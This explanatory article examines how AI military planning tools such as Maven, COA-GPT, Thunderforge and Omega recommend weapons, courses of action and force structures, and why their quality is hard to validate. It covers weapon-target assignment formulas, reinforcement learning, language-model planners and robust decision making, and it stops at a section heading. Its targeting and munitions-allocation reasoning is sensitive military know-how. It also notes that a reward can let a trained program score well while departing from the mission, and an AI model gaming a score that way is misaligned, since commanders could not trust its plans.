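# Can AI military planning tools choose weapons and force structures reliably, and what would show it?

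## What AI planning tools recommend, and what a good recommendation would be

An AI planning tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to propose or rank military options for a commander or staff. Vendors and officials also call it a "co-pilot" or a "decision support system". *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a largely American set of these systems and lists their tasks, which include matching a weapon to a target, drafting whole plans and forecasting the result of combat. Outside the United States, China's army has asked industry for software to support battalion and company commanders, and Japan wants AI to speed up its military decisions by 2027.

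Military staffs have planned with mathematical models for decades. Many of the newer tools add a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so an officer can ask for a plan in ordinary English and get several almost immediately. It is hard to tell whether those plans are good, because the usual way to check advice is to follow it many times and count the results, which no military can do with wars.

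A course of action (COA) is one proposed way to carry out a mission, specifying which units do what, where, when and with which weapons. Palantir, the American software company behind several of these tools, has demonstrated a chatbot that generates COAs. In the demonstration described in NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, an analyst asks how to respond to what may be an armoured battalion, and the software offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. A weapons mix is the number of each type of weapon or platform that a force holds or commits, such as 200 long-range missiles and 2,000 cheap drones. Force structure is the number, type and organisation of the units that a military maintains over years, such as armoured brigades and fighter squadrons.

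Planners test ideas with combat simulations, wargames and exercises. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the result of fighting from rules and data, with no human decisions during the run. For example, it might compute how many of forty incoming missiles get past a ship's defences. A wargame is a structured contest in which players' decisions change the course of a simulated conflict, as when two teams of officers take opposite sides in a fight over an island. American joint doctrine makes wargaming an integral part of planning, as Small Wars Journal notes, so staffs were doing it long before AI. In an exercise, real staffs or units rehearse operations, with or without live forces. At Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, the Army tried out an experimental course-of-action (COA) generator called COA-GPT, according to the U.S. Army's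 *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

Validation means checking how well a model or tool matches the real world for a stated use. A navy validates a missile model by firing missiles on a range and comparing their flights with the model's predictions. Verification checks only whether the code does what its programmers intended, so a verified model can still be wrong about how a war would unfold.

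### How soon the results of a decision appear

The decisions that these tools might inform differ enormously in how long anyone has to wait to find out what came of them.

| Decision | Question | When results appear | Results to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing a weapon with a target | Which platform and munition for this target? | Minutes | Thousands in one campaign |
| Deploying units | Which forces go where, and when? | Days to months | Dozens in one campaign |
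| Choosing a weapons mix | How many of each weapon to buy or commit? | Years | Very few, and only if there is a war |
| Setting force structure | Which units to maintain, and how to organise them? | Decades | Perhaps one in an officer's career |

Recommendations that pair weapons with targets get the most feedback. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI command-and-control platform, includes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes weapons platforms and munitions for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations. After a strike, a drone or satellite can often show whether the weapon hit. There are also many strikes to examine. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,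 said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets (about 340 a day) in 38 days of war with Iran.

Even this feedback is partial. A picture of a crater shows that the weapon landed, but not whether the building was what the staff believed it to be or whether a cheaper munition would have worked. It also doesn't show the effect of having fewer munitions left, so a pairing that looks right within minutes can prove wasteful months later. At the same conference, Stanley asked whether the department's supply chains could support that kind of conflict over months or years.

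Deployment decisions take longer to play out and come in smaller numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the decades-old 72-hour timeline on which American commands plan each day's air sorties. At one plan a day, a 38-day campaign yields 38 plans, compared with the 13,000 targets. The plans are not independent trials, because the aircraft, the crews and the enemy mostly carry over from one day to the next. Other deployment decisions hardly repeat. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the Iran war, according to an official cited in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The command would have had one such closure to learn from, and would have had to wait through weeks of cargo movements to see the results.

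A force buys its missiles and drones over years, and until it fights, it can learn almost nothing about whether it bought the right ones in the right numbers. Stanley said the difficulty is working out what to do today to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days, and conceded that the department is not good at understanding the data this would take. So planners rely on models. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reports that the US Air Force has asked industry for AI-assisted wargames in which players can try out weapons not yet fielded and weigh cost against risk. Buyers can learn from such a game how weapons perform under its rules and assumptions, but they cannot learn from it whether those weapons would perform the same way in a war.

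Force structure decisions take the longest to show their effects. In *Air Force Manpower Analysis Agency uses AI to predict Air Force’s future* (Reaves, 2026), First Lieutenant Richard Greszler, an Air Force manpower analyst, says, "To fully realize the effects of a manpower decision takes 30 years." By then the officers who made the decision have retired, and dozens of later decisions have also shaped the force.

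Feedback therefore gets scarcer as the stakes rise, if "stakes" means how much of a country's military power depends on one decision and how hard that decision is to undo. Even a low-stakes decision in this sense can kill civilians if it matches the wrong weapon to a target. A commander who finds that one munition fails against hardened bunkers can switch to another the same afternoon, but a government that finds in wartime that it has too few submarines cannot build more in time.

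Besides reducing the data, delay makes recommendations less reliable, because AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those they learned from. Probasco and colleagues point to models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that failed in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also observe that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, despite superb instruments and well-understood physics. A recommendation about the force of the 2050s has no comparable physics to rely on, and the enemy will spend the intervening years trying to make it wrong.

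### What is in use

Most public statements about these tools come from the people who sell them or the officials who bought them, so it helps to separate documented facts from claims and to ask what each fact is evidence for.

Maven's record is the best documented. The government owns it and Palantir develops it, and it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which brings stable long-term funding, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). A senior official told Harper's conference audience that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Tom's Hardware put active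 users at just over 20,000 that spring, so the counts evidently do not all measure the same thing. From October every Marine Corps command could use it. Stanley says it is now spreading from intelligence work into force disposition, modelling and simulation, readiness and budget data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

This evidence shows that many people use Maven and that the Pentagon intends to keep paying for it, but not that the weapons Maven proposes are the right ones. A staff could adopt a tool this quickly because its advice is excellent, or because it replaces six older computer systems and greatly reduces typing.

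Less is known about the newer Agent Network, which the Pentagon, now calling itself the Department of War, launched in June 2026. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials also expect it to recommend courses of action. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation but announced no results with the launch. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence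 security official from outside the programme, speaking about agents in general, said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is aimed more directly at planning. Most public information about it comes from Scale AI, a company that works on it. On the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, wrote that its agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to validate courses of action. By autumn the company was advertising a result. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes an eBook on the project's work at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. A news item, *Media Monitor* (2026), attributes the figure to independent testing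 by "a leading defense research organization", in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The item does not identify the organisation, the number of teams or how the work was scored. The test may have been sound, but the figure is a vendor's claim until those details are public.

CASTLE, a suite of applications that the Air Force Manpower Analysis Agency was developing and testing in January 2026, belongs at the slow end of the scale. The agency trained its model on decades of records of promotion, retention and recruitment. One application projects the size of the workforce, another produces recruitment plans, and leaders can adjust a policy and see how the projection changes. Reaves reports that the agency expects CASTLE to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than traditional analysis. Personnel data are plentiful by military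 standards, so forecasts of how many people will stay in uniform next year may well be good. Greszler claims high certainty only for short-term outcomes, such as the first year or two of training. CASTLE does not choose weapons, and a correct headcount for 2050 would not show that the force could win.

A brief search of public sources found no case of an armed force letting an AI tool select its force structure, though a military would have reasons to keep such work classified. The search did find AI used in related work. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* mentions an Army project to build agents that automate the planning and budgeting process that funds its forces. Shephard's *How deepening AI usage can boost efficiency and maximise effects for forces* says that a British company, Whitespace, has helped the Ministry of Defence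 to move procurement decisions "from spreadsheets into the AI realm". The nearest case is probably WarMatrix, an AI-assisted wargaming system. Heckmann (2026), in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, reports that the Air Force hopes to use it to define the attributes it needs in future weapons.

The Air Force's new force design moves the service towards AI, autonomy and integrated sensors (Fletcher, 2026, *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy*), and the Coast Guard's updated plan includes Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). In both plans AI is something to acquire, and neither report describes an AI tool as having chosen the plan, though the headlines could suggest it.

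### Five things that "good" can mean

Someone who calls a tool's recommendation good may be making any of these claims:

1. The plan is viable: the available forces could carry it out within limits such as fuel, range and time.
2. The tool is consistent: it gives the same answer to the same problem.
3. The plan does well in a model, usually a combat simulation.
4. The plan beats the alternatives against an opponent who thinks and adapts.
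5. The plan would do well in war.

People move between these claims without noticing, though evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. Viability is the easiest to check and the least demanding. The best-known American trials measured viability, which in those trials meant, according to War on the Rocks, whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and force composition. By that measure, a plan to send ten aircraft up the most heavily defended valley in the country is viable if they have enough fuel, however likely they are to be shot down.

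A recommendation can be legal, consistent and optimal in a tool's model and still fail against a real opponent. Probasco and colleagues use rock, paper, scissors as an example of a question about an opponent that no amount of data can fully answer. To extend their example, suppose that a tool recommends moves, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that its developers test it on a simulated opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Rock then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, while scissors scores 0 and paper −0.4. Always recommending rock is legal, consistent and the best possible answer in the model, but a person who notices the pattern after a few rounds can win every later round by playing paper.

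The safest policy against a thinking opponent is to choose rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal probability. It averages 0 whatever the opponent does, including in the model, where rock scores 0.4. A buyer who compared the two tools by simulation would therefore pick the rock tool, which a human player would easily beat. The random policy also fails the consistency test, because it deliberately gives different answers to the same problem. Consistency is still worth having, but a tool should be consistent in its assessment of the options (a third each), not necessarily in the move it recommends on a given day.

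War is a much more complex game, and being predictable is not as harmful in every military problem. A resupply schedule behind friendly lines may need to satisfy little more than the first three claims, because its success depends less on what the enemy does than the success of an attack does.

Beating a clever opponent in a wargame also doesn't show that a plan would do well in war, because both players follow the same rules, which may be wrong. If the rules exaggerate how often missiles hit, the better player will learn to rely on missiles and will win, but the lesson will be false. Conversely, a plan that would have worked in the field may score badly in a model that leaves out the reason it works. A tool can therefore pass on viability, consistency and model score without anyone learning much about how its plans would fare in war, so the five claims are not successive steps toward success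 in war.

Many of the figures that officials and vendors publish measure speed, which is not one of the five. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or days into ones that take seconds, in a statement quoted by CSET. The US Navy's new AI strategy uses "Mean Time to Effect", the time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response, as its key metric, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Speed matters in war, where a decent plan can beat an excellent one that arrives later. But these figures don't measure the quality of plans, and a staff that acted on bad plans twice as fast would improve its score on such a metric.

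### Why a won battle does not prove a good plan

A decision is good if it was the best choice given what the staff could have known at the time. Its outcome also depends on weather, breakdowns, enemy mistakes and luck, so winning or losing a war does not settle whether the tool's recommendations were good.

A single result is weak evidence of whether a planning tool has produced a good plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good plan wins 70% of the time and a poor plan 40%, and that an observer starts by thinking the two equally likely. If the tool's side wins, the probability that the plan was good rises from 50% to 64%, which is too low to justify equipping an army on that basis. Raising it above 95% would take six straight wins in independent battles of the same kind. If the good plan wins 55% of the time and the poor one 50%, which may be closer to the advantage a planning tool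 would bring, it would take 31. A defeat would not be conclusive either, because the good plan in the first example loses 30% of the time.

Luck would average out over enough battles. A deeper problem is that nobody sees how the other options would have turned out. If a plan achieves its aim but loses twenty aircraft, it is recorded as a success, even though another available plan might have achieved the same aim while losing only five. Analysts use the term regret for the gap between the result of the chosen option and that of the best option for the scenario that occurred. If the second plan was the best one, the regret here is fifteen aircraft, but the record shows only a victory. The problem is worst when one side is much stronger, because it will win with nearly any plan, so its victory is almost no evidence that it chose a good one.

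Outcomes are informative evidence when decisions repeat, each result is quick to observe, and somebody arranges a fair comparison. Weapon pairing comes closest to meeting those conditions. But a high hit rate for the tool proves little if staffs give it the easy targets and keep the hard ones. An armed force could learn much more by following the tool on some targets and the staff's own choice on others of the same kind, and recording the results of both. Such a comparison is hard to imagine for a deployment, because trying the second plan would require a second campaign. It is not feasible for force structure, because a country has only one air force at a time.

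## How a recommendation is computed, and where errors enter

If nobody can compare the results of two force structures, the next best check is to examine how a tool arrived at its recommendation. Published systems use three methods, alone or together. Optimisation software scores possible allocations with a formula and looks for the best one. Search and learning programs try plans in a simulated battle and keep those that score well. Language models write a plan from a description of the mission. All three methods rely on some numbers and judgements that people supply beforehand, and correct computation cannot fix errors in those inputs.

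### Optimisation

Analysts have studied the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. A force has a limited stock of weapons and a list of targets, and must decide how many weapons of each type to fire at each target. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, look for the assignment that leaves the least target value surviving, on average:

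minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every i

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| j | A target | The target list |
| i | A type of weapon | The inventory |
| Vⱼ | The value of target j | Somebody's judgement |
| pᵢⱼ | The probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j | Tests, models and intelligence |
| Wᵢ | The number of weapons of type i available | The inventory |
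| xᵢⱼ | The number of weapons of type i to fire at target j, a whole number | The software's answer |

Σⱼ sums over all targets, and Πᵢ multiplies over all weapon types. If one weapon destroys a target with probability pᵢⱼ, it fails with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ such weapons all fail with probability (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ. The product over weapon types is therefore the chance that the target survives every weapon assigned to it. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value. The inequality prevents the software from assigning more weapons than the force has.

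Suppose a planner has four identical missiles to fire at a headquarters worth 10 points and a radar worth 2, and each missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. The best split sends three missiles at the headquarters and one at the radar, which leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.5³ + 2 × 0.5 = 2.25 points. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular shortcut, maximum marginal return, which assigns one weapon at a time to the target where it removes the most expected value. In this example, the first three missiles go to the headquarters and remove 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. The fourth would remove only 0.625 points there but 1 at the radar, so it goes to the radar, and the shortcut reaches the best split.

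Larger problems are much harder. There are about 10²⁶ ways to send 20 different weapons at 20 targets, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods found the best answer for up to 80 of each, and came close for 200 of each within a few seconds. So for static problems of that size, finding the best assignment stopped being the main difficulty two decades ago.

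Missile defence software may have to choose targets and steer interceptors at the same time, and solving both together exactly takes too long for real-time use. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes the usual simplification, in which the software scores each interceptor-target pair by combining several measurements with fixed weights, then finds the assignment with the best total score. That assignment is optimal for those weights, but different weights could produce a different one.

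The choice of objective matters just as much. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) sets out several objectives for the same problem, including one that subtracts a penalty for the weapons used and one that maximises the chance of hitting every target. The example of the four missiles shows how much the best plan can change with the objective. The third column below subtracts 1.5 points for each missile fired, and bold marks the best plan in each column.

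| Missiles at headquarters / radar | Expected surviving value | Surviving value plus missile cost | Chance of destroying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 2.63 | 8.63 | 0% |
| 3 / 1 | **2.25** | 8.25 | 44% |
| 2 / 2 | 3.00 | 9.00 | **56%** |
| 2 / 0 | 4.50 | **7.50** | 0% |

The software would be right all three times. Before it runs, somebody has to decide whether the operation requires destroying the radar, perhaps because aircraft will fly past it an hour later. Norkin shows how to include such a decision in the problem by setting a minimum probability of destroying a particular target.

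Unless the formula includes a penalty for each missile fired, it gives no reason to save any, because one more missile can only lower the surviving value. Commanders often want to save some. Andy Markoff, who now runs the defence company Smack Technologies, served with the US Marine Raiders in Mosul in 2016. In Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), he recalls holding munitions back for targets that might appear later, and doing the sums in his head. A penalty per missile only roughly represents that later need. The right penalty depends on how long the fighting will last, which nobody knows.

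Multiplying the failure chances also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose jamming makes every missile miss on half of all days, and every missile hits on the other half. The average hit rate is still 50%, but the three-and-one plan now leaves an expected 6 points, not the 2.25 the formula gives, because both targets survive on half the days.

The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that all the weapons fire at once. Norkin notes that a battery has the same chance of a hit if it fires one missile at a time and stops after a hit. With a 50% hit rate and up to three missiles, that uses 1.75 missiles on average instead of three. This saves missiles only if there is time to check the result between shots and observers can tell whether the target has been destroyed.

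Mammadov and colleagues spread the calculation across platforms that each see only some of the targets and know only their own weapons. This avoids relying on a central computer that the enemy could knock out. The platforms have only the target list and the target values in common, so an error in a target's value would misdirect all of them.

### Search and reinforcement learning in a simulation

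The second method uses a simulated battle instead of a formula, because a formula is of little use when a plan unfolds over hours and the enemy responds. Developers supply a simulator, a list of permitted actions, an opponent and a scoring rule, and the software searches for behaviour that scores well.

The simplest version generates many plans, runs each through the simulator and keeps the one with the best results, which may just have been lucky. If each of 100 plans would win half its battles, and the software runs each plan ten times, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them wins nine or more. The software would then recommend that plan and report a success rate of 90% or better, when the true rate is 50%. Rerunning the chosen plan with fresh random numbers takes little computation and exposes the mistake, so a buyer should ask whether the developers did it.

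Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many battles, it has learned a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. An officer cannot read a policy in advance the way they could read a plan.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) compares a language-model planner with programs trained this way. The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units must cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The better of the two learning methods used a single human demonstration, followed by 112,000 simulated battles.

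In TigerClaw, the player gains 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and 10 for each friendly unit lost. A tank therefore counts the same as a scout. A plan that gets twelve units across, destroys ten enemy units and loses eight of its own scores 120 + 100 − 80 = 140. A plan that gets ten across, destroys eight and loses four also scores 140. None of these terms rewards seizing the objective, which the mission statement gives as the final aim, so a program could learn to score very well by doing something slightly different from the mission.

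The result also depends on how the simulated enemy behaves. In TigerClaw, enemy ground units move to fixed positions at the crossings and shoot at whatever comes into range, while enemy aircraft fly a fixed patrol. A program that fights the same defence 112,000 times can learn that defence's gaps without learning how to attack defences in general. Goecks and Waytowich write that the trained programs cannot adapt to new forces or terrain without retraining.

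Smack Technologies sells a tool of this kind, called Omega. In CNA's *Pentagon pressure to move AI faster drives Smack's new funding round*, the company says Omega uses reinforcement learning to produce options in minutes and repair a disrupted plan in seconds. According to Military Times, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and sets units and boundaries, and Omega proposes which targets to strike and in what order over a month or two, with the pros and cons of each option. These are the company's descriptions, and Military Times does not report what score the software maximises. An officer comparing two options would need to know, because a score based on targets destroyed could rank them differently from one based on missiles remaining.

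### Language models that draft plans

A large language model needs no training battles because it has already learned from a great deal of writing, some of it about war. Given instructions, it produces text that is likely to come next. Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT on such a model. Their 2024 version used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind the models of 2026, so its scores are out of date, but its design still shows clearly how such tools work.

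The instructions give the model the role of assisting a military commander and include short excerpts of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and on offensive and defensive tasks. The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain with the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and exact position. One version also receives a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The model returns a named COA, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user can ask for changes in ordinary English.

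Goecks and Waytowich tested the tool by generating five plans with each version and running each plan ten times in TigerClaw. Some versions received no human help, while others received one or two fixed pieces of advice. The first piece was to make both friendly aviation units attack the enemy aviation unit. The researchers compared the plans' scores with those of the trained programs and of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

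Without advice, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than every earlier trained program. The version with images roughly matched those programs, and scored higher than them after receiving advice. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below the human expert, whose results varied more. COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, while the best earlier program needed 112,000 training battles.

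It also lost more friendly units than the trained programs or the human, even after advice. Goecks and Waytowich suggest one reason is that COA-GPT gives each unit a single order at the start, while its competitors could issue new orders throughout the battle. This handicap makes its high scores more impressive, but it also means the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of planning. The human was playing a video game in real time, not writing a plan for others to carry out.

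The fifty runs are also weaker evidence than fifty independent runs would be. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so most of the variation comes from differences among the five plans, and the effective sample size is closer to five than to fifty. All five plans address a single scenario against an enemy that does not adapt, which Goecks and Waytowich themselves call simplistic. People who knew that scenario gave the advice, so some of the improvement is due to them.

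COA-GPT's test gave the model a list of enemy units, which is perhaps its most generous assumption. A real staff has to infer where the enemy is and what it will do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, point out that plans depend heavily on this assessment, and that an inaccurate one can produce a manoeuvre plan that fails and puts troops at greater risk. Because the test supplied a perfect assessment, it could not measure how the plans would hold up with an imperfect one. Park and colleagues add that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited because of military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

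### Pairing a language model with a simulator

A language model can also propose plans for a simulator to test before an officer sees any. Scale AI described Thunderforge this way, and *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of this kind in detail. The system divides the work among several AI agents. One finds routes, another estimates the success, losses and time for each route, and a third writes a schedule of moves and missile launches for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then sends back for repair any plan that breaks limits, such as those on ammunition. Plans that pass go into a simulated air battle against an opponent that uses a separate AI model to predict where the attackers are heading.

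The checker addresses a real weakness, since language models can write plans that sound sensible but that no aircraft could fly. Huang and colleagues report that, compared with a single language model that writes the plan in one step, the system raised mission success from 72% to 86%, a relative gain of 19.4%, and cut losses by 41.7%. Both results come from tests against the simplest opponent, which the paper labels "No_Brain". In a separate test against the predictive opponent, the system succeeded in 61% of runs and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 49%.

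Scores depend strongly on what controls the enemy. In the easier setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans succeeded 100% of the time when GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, controlled the defence, 59% against No_Brain and 48% against the predictive opponent. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The 100% may come from as few as twelve runs, judging by the averages printed beside it, but twelve successes in twelve would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 48%.

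Giving a defence a predictive model can make it easier to beat. One plan succeeded 62% of the time against a defence with no predictive model, 90% against one with an ordinarily trained model, and 53% after Huang and colleagues retrained the model to pay more attention to bombers. They think decoys had misled the ordinary version. Testing the plan only against that version would have made planners far too confident in it.

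Simulation exposed a problem in one plan that a language model had missed on paper. Huang and colleagues asked the model and human experts to rank seven plans on paper, then ranked the same plans by simulation. The model put Plan 2 fourth, but in simulation the forces following that plan flew into concentrated fire, and it came sixth. The experts had also put it sixth, and their ranking differed from the simulated one only in the order of the top two plans. If the simulator is accurate, this suggests the experts judged the plans well. But the simulator is two-dimensional and each run covers at most 20 seconds, so its agreement with the experts shows little about how the plans would work over a whole operation.

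Elsewhere, the paper gives success rates for seven numbered plans against the predictive opponent. Plan 7 has the highest rate, 73%, but it is last in the simulation ranking. The plan numbers may refer to different sets of plans. If they refer to the same set, either the ranking gives success rates very little weight or one of the results is wrong.

### Missing data and unmade choices

Combining the methods removes some errors, but not those in the inputs they share. Both the simulator and the formula need hit probabilities, and a wrong one can change the recommendation without any visible sign. In the four-missile example, if the missile's true hit probability against the headquarters were 80% rather than 50%, the best split would be two and two. A figure from a test range can go out of date as soon as the enemy buries its headquarters or buys a new jammer.

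Missing limits cause similar errors. Ahuja and colleagues describe their formula as a simplified version of the problem, to which practical users may add rules such as a maximum number of weapons per target. Software can enforce such rules only if somebody writes them down. Experienced officers know many unwritten rules, such as that two units cannot use one road at the same time, and may not think to mention them until a plan breaks one.

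Language models add their own problem, because they can write a convincing justification for a judgement that nobody has made. COA-GPT's instructions require each plan to explain why it is feasible within limits of time, space and resources. But the mission text sets no deadline, and the unit list gives each unit's type, side and position but not its fuel or ammunition. The model therefore has to claim that a plan is feasible without the facts needed to show it. Each plan must also explain why it is "acceptable", meaning that it balances cost and risk against the advantage gained, but the instructions don't state how many losses the commander would accept.

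An optimiser cannot run until somebody enters a value for the headquarters and, if using weapons is to count against a plan, a penalty for each missile. A critic can then challenge both numbers. A language model will write that a plan "balances risk and reward" whether or not anybody has decided how much risk is worth taking. Staffs can guard against this by stating the acceptable losses and the required reserve before they ask for a plan, then checking the plan against those figures.

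### One number can decide the recommendation

A disputed number can determine a recommendation even when every calculation is correct. Consider two weapons mixes, each given an invented score out of 100 for how much of its mission the force achieves. Mix A relies on a small stock of excellent missiles, while mix B has fewer of those missiles and many cheap drones.

| | Short war | Long war | Regret in a short war | Regret in a long war | Maximum regret |
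|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix A | 90 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Mix B | 70 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected score. If p is the probability that the war is short, A's expected score is 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p, and B's is 70p + 65(1 − p) = 65 + 5p. The two are equal when 45p = 25, which gives p ≈ 0.56. An analyst who puts the chance of a short war at 60% will therefore get A, by 70 to 68, while a colleague who puts it at 50% will get B, by 67.5 to 65.

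Neither analyst has made a mistake, and too few comparable wars are on record to show which one is right. A tool that prints "Mix A: 70, Mix B: 68, recommend A" hides the disagreement. Reporting that A is better if the chance of a short war exceeds 56% would be more helpful, because the commander could then see what the choice depends on.

Another rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could fall behind the other option. B falls 20 points behind A in a short war, and A falls 25 behind B in a long one, so the rule chooses B without using any probabilities. This suits a buyer who cares most about avoiding a disastrous mistake. It can be too cautious for a buyer with good reason to expect a short war, since at a 90% chance of a short war A's expected score is 85 and B's is 69.5.

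The regret rule still depends on contestable scores. If B scored 64 in a short war instead of 70, its maximum regret would be 26 and the rule would choose A. The recommendation also depends on which options are listed, so a contractor could change it by proposing a weapon that nobody buys. Suppose a third mix, C, scores 100 in a short war and 20 in a long one. Its maximum regret is 45, the highest of the three, so the rule rejects it. But C raises the best short-war score to 100, which raises B's maximum regret to 30 and leaves A's at 25, so the rule now chooses A instead of B.

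### Robust decision making

Real munitions planning has had the same weakness. In a dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, Loeb (2005) found that the process the United States then used to buy precision munitions predicted demand from a few specific scenarios and left cost out of the core calculation. Planners could not easily see how a stockpile suited to one war would perform in another.

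RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making to replace analysis that rests on one best estimate of the future (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, 2013). In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues apply it to the mix of munitions that a force should hold. They test each candidate plan against a wide range of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails to meet its goals. The study's central calculation is a fast model that allocates weapons to targets, so optimisation is one step in a larger test.

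An analyst comparing the two mixes might try 20 lengths of war, ten hit rates for the drones and ten rates of resupply, which makes 2,000 futures. The computer scores A and B in each, and the analyst marks every future in which a mix scores below 60. The analyst might find that A fails in wars longer than 70 days unless factories can double missile production, while B fails only if the drones' hit rate falls by half. Officials can investigate both findings by asking factories how quickly they could expand and by testing the drones against new jammers.

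The results can also suggest a better plan than either of the originals. Lempert, Warren and colleagues say the method can help planners find adaptive strategies, which change over time. For example, a government might buy mix A now and pay to keep a drone factory ready, with an agreement to start production if a war lasts more than thirty days.

This is a better answer than a single expected score, especially for purchases that take years. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* recommends it for investment decisions when there is too little evidence to assign probabilities to future threats. For choices that repeat often, such as pairing weapons with targets, there may be good data on frequencies, and it makes sense to use them.

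Robust decision making still depends on what people count as success. If the pass mark is 60, mix B passes in both the short and the long war, while mix A passes only in the short one. Raising the pass mark to 80 leaves A passing in the short war and B failing in both. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), who study defence budgets under extreme uncertainty, conclude that aiming for a good-enough result across many possibilities is usually better than maximising the expected one. They also find that a preference for robustness shifts money towards some kinds of defence and away from others. A ministry that adopts the method should therefore disclose that its choice of method already favours some purchases over others.

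More fundamentally, the method covers only the futures that somebody listed. Suppose the enemy develops a cheap device that makes drones attack the wrong targets, and in that war A scores 50 and B scores 10. B's regret is then 40, twice the highest regret in the original table. None of the 2,000 futures includes the device, because they vary only the length of the war, the hit rate and the resupply. A low hit rate does not represent drones that attack their own side, and running 200,000 combinations of the same three quantities would not reveal the problem.

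## Trials that score AI plans against human plans

A buyer who distrusts a tool's formula can test its plans by giving the same problem to the tool and to a human staff, then having someone score both answers. The US Air Force ran three such trials in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, judges found 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable, compared with 48% of those that people wrote.

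### The three DASH trials

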